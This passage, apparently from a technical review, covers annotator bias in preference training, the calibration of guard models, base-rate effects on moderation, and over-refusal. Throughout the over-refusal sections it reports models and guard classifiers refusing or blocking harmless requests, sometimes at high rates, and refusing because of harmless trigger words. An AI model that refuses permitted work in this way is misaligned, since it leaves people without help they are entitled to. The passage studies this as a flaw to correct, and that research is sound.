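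Another approach corrects for bias in the labels. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) signed responses with first names that suggest a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators with varying biases toward some of the names. An annotator with the average bias would pick the response with the favored kind of name about 73% of the time when both responses were equally good. After ordinary DPO, a policy that had started with an even split used the favored kind of name 96% of the time.

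Their method gives each annotator k a bias θ_k, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ_k · (δ_A − δ_B))

where δ is 1 if a response has the favored kind of name and 0 otherwise. Training can then attribute a preference for the name to the annotator instead of the response. This removed 81% to 95% of the shift, although the simulated annotators followed the same formula that the method assumes, which real annotators may not.

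This method, like that of Ng and colleagues, can't distinguish a bias that every annotator shares from a sound preference. By default, Ferrara and colleagues keep the feature as common as it was in the starting model. If that model already favored one group, the developer has to choose a different target.

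## Guard models: unreliable scores and harmless requests refused

A mistaken guard model can stop a user from getting any answer, whereas a biased reward model changes what a policy writes. Most guards are fine-tuned language models. Like the judges and reward models above, they can be overconfident and can react to words that merely tend to accompany harm. A policy that has learned to refuse harmful requests can react to the same words even without a guard.

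### From token probabilities to a verdict

A guard receives the text to check and an instruction that describes what counts as unsafe. Its answer begins with a verdict word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Like any language model, it gives every possible next token a score z, called a logit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to turn these scores into a probability. One ignores all tokens except the two verdict words:

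P(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe)) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe)

If the logit for "unsafe" is 2 higher than the logit for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 88%. The guard flags the text if this probability exceeds a threshold, usually 50%, and many guards then output the type of harm.

A developer can use the verdict to block a prompt before the policy answers it, or a response before the user sees it. OpenAI and Anthropic also filter training data with classifiers, as described earlier. Blocking and filtering depend only on which side of the threshold a text's score falls on. A guard can also supply a safety reward, such as 1 − P(unsafe), in which case the size of the probability also matters.

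### Nine guards in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 datasets. For prompts, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error, at 14.4 percentage points, and Meta's original Llama Guard had the highest, at 28.5. For responses, the average error ranged from 11.4 to 28.0 points. The guards were generally overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

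Two small tests suggest why. Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 76% probability of being safe, but 18% when the prompt was the word "unsafe". When Llama Guard 3 judged a blank response, it gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after a harmless prompt and 16% after a harmful one. It was largely judging the prompt, although it had been instructed to judge the response.

The researchers tried three remedies that don't require retraining. The first was temperature scaling, a simpler version of Platt scaling. They fitted the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others. Contextual calibration divides the probability of each verdict by its probability on a blank input, then rescales the results to add up to one. Batch calibration makes a similar correction using the average probability over many real inputs.

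| Average calibration error | No remedy | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts and temperature scaling for responses, but the gains were small. Temperature scaling never lowered a guard's average error by more than 3.3 points. Contextual calibration improved five of the six guards that judge prompts, by at most 2.9 points, but made WildGuard much worse. WildGuard had given a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by 199. Its error fell almost to zero on a set of harmful prompts but rose from 33.8 to 58.7 on OpenAI's mixed moderation set,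 as one would expect if the corrected guard flagged almost everything.

Temperature scaling worked better in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which tested six general-purpose language models as moderators. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the test items, and calibration error on the other half fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The comparison is loose because the models were different, but a temperature probably works best on the kind of text it was fitted on. Temperature scaling doesn't change any verdicts when the threshold is 50%.

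### Guards in 2026

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of newer guards on seven public test sets. One of these, PHTest, contains harmless prompts with harmful-looking words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The F1 score in the table combines the share of harmful texts that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect guard scores 100.

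| Guard | Calibration error | False alarms on PHTest | F1 on mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8 | 12.1% | 84.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5 | 5.2% | 78.1 |
| WildGuard | 10.9 | 23.0% | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.8 | 26.7% | 82.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7 | 6.8% | 75.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1 | 2.0% | 35.7 |

Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, both from 2025, were less well calibrated than Llama Guard 3 from 2024. These errors look smaller than those Liu and colleagues found in 2024, but WildGuard's error on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, was also lower, at 8.0 points compared with 19.8 in the 2024 study. The guard and dataset were the same, so some difference in procedure must explain the gap, and the lower averages aren't evidence of progress. The ranking isn't stable either. On Hu's test items, WildGuard had an error of 9.2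 points and Llama Guard 3 had 15.5.

The guards with few false alarms on PHTest tended to miss more harm. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that heavy supervised fine-tuning made its guard flag harmless inputs more often, and adds a stage of reinforcement learning to correct this.

LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, is an exception to the rule that graders are discriminative. It estimates how probable the text is under each label and computes

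s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

If both labels are equally common, σ(s) is the probability that the text is unsafe. A guard trained in this way has to account for every word, whereas an ordinary guard needs only a few words that separate the labels. Lek and colleagues tested this by attaching the same safe response to a harmless prompt and to a harmful one. With the harmful prompt, the share of responses flagged rose 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard, but only 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, two ordinary guards that use separate instructions for prompts and responses, so this particular error can be avoided more simply.

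Calibration error is an average, so a judge with a low one can still make serious mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that outputs only the probability of a label. Its calibration error on human-labeled responses was 1.4 points, but it passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses with at least 93% confidence.

### When harmful requests are rare

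Harmful requests make up a far larger share of public test sets than of ordinary traffic. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. A guard that catches 95% of them flags 95. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless requests, it raises 999 false alarms, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. On a test set that was half harmful, about 99% of the same guard's alarms would be correct.

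Calibrated scores shift in the same way, as they did for Perspective API. If a score of 90% is accurate on a test set where half the examples are harmful, the same score means a 0.9% probability of harm in this traffic. An alarm would be more likely right than wrong only if the guard's score exceeded 99.9%. Setting a threshold that high requires scores that reliably distinguish 99% from 99.9%, which a guard may not provide if it gives most of its verdicts near-certain scores.

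This doesn't mean that the threshold should always be so high, because blocking a harmless request and answering a harmful one have different costs. Hu writes the expected cost per request as

R = (1 − π)·(false alarm rate) + π·λ·(miss rate)

where π is the share of requests that are harmful and λ is how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. If p is a calibrated probability of harm in actual traffic, the cost is lowest when the guard flags everything with p above 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with λ = 99 it is 1%. The guard in the example is better than no guard whenever λ exceeds about 10.5, even though 91% of its alarms are wrong. For requests about biological weapons, a developer might reasonably set λ in the thousands, but for rude jokes it might be below 10.

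Under the same formula, the better guard depends on how common harmful items are and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In Hu's tests, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones, while WildGuard wrongly flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%. If half the items are harmful and both errors are equally bad, WildGuard is clearly better. If 0.1% are harmful, WildGuard is better only when a miss is at least 351 times as bad as a false alarm. Some of Hu's harmless items were written to look harmful, so both guards would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary traffic.

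A developer can send flagged requests to a second guard instead of refusing them all. If the second guard had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first guard's, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones, so 90% of the confirmed alarms would be right. But guards often make the same mistakes. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16, compared with about three expected if errors were independent. False alarms may overlap in the same way, since several guards react to the same harmful-looking words.

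In a training filter, a false alarm removes one document instead of blocking one user's answer. Losing a random 1% of harmless documents would hardly matter. But if all of them came from a subject that made up 2% of the collection, such as toxicology, the filter would remove half of the subject.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

*Over-refusal* is when a policy refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Paul Röttger and colleagues released the early standard test, XSTest, in 2023. Its 250 safe prompts use harmful-looking words in harmless ways. Current models have almost solved it. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on prompts from public test sets in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those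 in a harder set called FalseReject.

Users can't always tell whether the policy or a guard refused their request, but Jordan counted the two kinds of refusal separately. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts chosen because strong models tend to refuse them, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2%. Anthropic's classifier blocked another 17.4% before the model could answer, nearly three times as many.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on the subject. In *HealMed* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Google refused at most 0.44% of medical questions in nine languages. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology prompts 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 41.7% of the time, although the test had only 12 benign prompts, each asked five times. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the whole set, including the prompts that weren't benign. *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and several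 African languages, found that models often refused close to half of its benign prompts. Its researchers suspect that the models were reacting to individual words instead of the meaning of the sentence.

### Refusal triggers

Safety training usually includes harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied what else a model learns from these pairs. One training request asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but "Can you help me" and "create a video" are also paired with the refusal. Such harmless wording, which Xue and colleagues call a *refusal trigger*, is a spurious feature for the label "refuse".

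Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 without safety training and measured how often it refused the rewritten requests. It refused 3.6% of them before fine-tuning and all of them after training on harmful requests alone. When ordinary harmless examples received 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71.4%.

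A close paraphrase of the requests left the refusal rate at 70.6%, while a version that dropped several details lowered it to 45.4%. When a similarly trained model was given everyday requests from another dataset, the ones it refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal activations than the ones it answered.

The remedy was to use the rewritten requests, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless training examples. The same wording then appears with both refusals and answers, so it no longer predicts a refusal. Ordinary harmless examples are less effective because they seldom contain that wording. Xue and colleagues needed only 248 rewritten requests, compared with about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. They tested both kinds of data with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning.

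| Result for Llama 3 | Before | Alpaca examples | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: refuses everyday requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Fine-tuning: refuses school mathematics | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning: refuses OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuning: answers harmful requests | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: refuses everyday requests | 5.0% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
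| Reinforcement learning: refuses school mathematics | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning: refuses OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: answers harmful requests | 84.6% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

The rewritten requests reduced over-refusal in every test where it was common, but the model also answered more harmful requests than with Alpaca. It still refused more than half the prompts on OR-Bench-Hard. With reinforcement learning, over-refusal mostly affected prompts that looked harmful and hardly spread to everyday requests or mathematics. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the figures may miss evasive answers.

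*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a small model trained to reason through possible harmless meanings of a request before it decides. The model had the best balance of safety and helpfulness among open models of similar type and size.

### The same refusal phrase every time

The refusals in the training data can also contribute to the problem. They often begin with a standard phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by an explanation. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two parts. They fine-tuned four small base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only how the responses to the harmful requests were written. The table gives the share of prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered.

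| Response to harmful requests in training | Safe XSTest prompts | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, then explanation | 39% | 2% |
| Explanation, then refusal phrase | 60% | 4% |
| Refusal phrase only | 48% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the harmful act | 80% | 5% |

Leaving out the phrase nearly doubled the share of safe prompts that the model answered, but the model also answered a few more harmful ones. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with the share of safe prompts it answered rising from 49% to 75%.

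The wording of the phrase doesn't seem to be the main problem. When every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!" instead, the model answered only 44% of the safe prompts. With 15 different refusal phrases, it answered 55%. A fixed opening probably makes the task too easy, because the model can learn to produce the same first words whenever a prompt looks dangerous. To explain why counterfeiting is illegal, it has to identify what the user wants.

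Kim and Kim also added the refusal phrase only to training requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while its results for the other words, except "money", stayed about the same. When the word was "money", the share of harmless "money" questions it answered fell from 60% to 36%, but that share also fell to 42% when any other word was chosen. The "money" result is less convincing because most of the fall occurred without pairing the phrase with "money".

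### Do a guard's false alarms teach a policy to refuse?

These findings don't establish that policies refuse harmless requests because guards wrongly flagged similar ones during training. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that traces a policy's refusals to the false positives of a guard or safety reward. Refusal triggers also show that a policy can learn to refuse harmless requests without such errors. Even if every refusal in Xue and colleagues' training data were correct, the model would still learn to associate harmless wording with refusing.

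A guard that wrongly flags harmless requests could still plausibly train a policy to refuse them. Suppose a policy writes eight responses to the question about killing a mosquito, six helpful answers and two refusals. The guard gives each answer a 70% probability of being unsafe and each refusal 5%. If the reward is the probability of being safe, each answer gets 0.30 and each refusal 0.95. GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.46, which leaves −0.16 for an answer and +0.49 for a refusal, so the policy learns to refuse. If the guard had judged only the prompt, all eight rewards would be equal and subtracting the mean would cancel the error.

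A filter could have a similar effect, without giving any reward, if it removed harmless requests that contain harmful-looking words. Xue and colleagues used examples of this kind to prevent over-refusal. The effect of filtering them out is also untested.

The closest experiment on rewards concerns missed harm rather than false alarms. Lee and colleagues trained two small policies with GRPO, using 1 − P(harmful) from Jev as the reward on harmful prompts. In all 11 runs with this reward, the amount of harmful text that Jev confidently passed fell, though mostly more slowly than the amount it caught. When they rounded the reward to 0 or 1, the amount it confidently passed rose in both runs. The judge's misses can therefore affect the policy, and the form of the reward matters. But Jev raised no confident false alarms in the offline tests. On harmless prompts, the reward was based on 1 − P(refusal)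 instead, so a false alarm about harm on those prompts could not have affected the policy.

Xue and colleagues' reinforcement learning run produced a policy that refused 98.5% of OR-Bench-Hard, but they didn't report how often their rule-based reward penalized harmless answers. The policy may have learned to refuse from mistaken penalties or generalized from correct ones. Repeating the run after correcting only the mistaken penalties would distinguish these explanations. A developer who already knows which training prompts are harmless can reward answering them without waiting for that result, as Lee and colleagues did.
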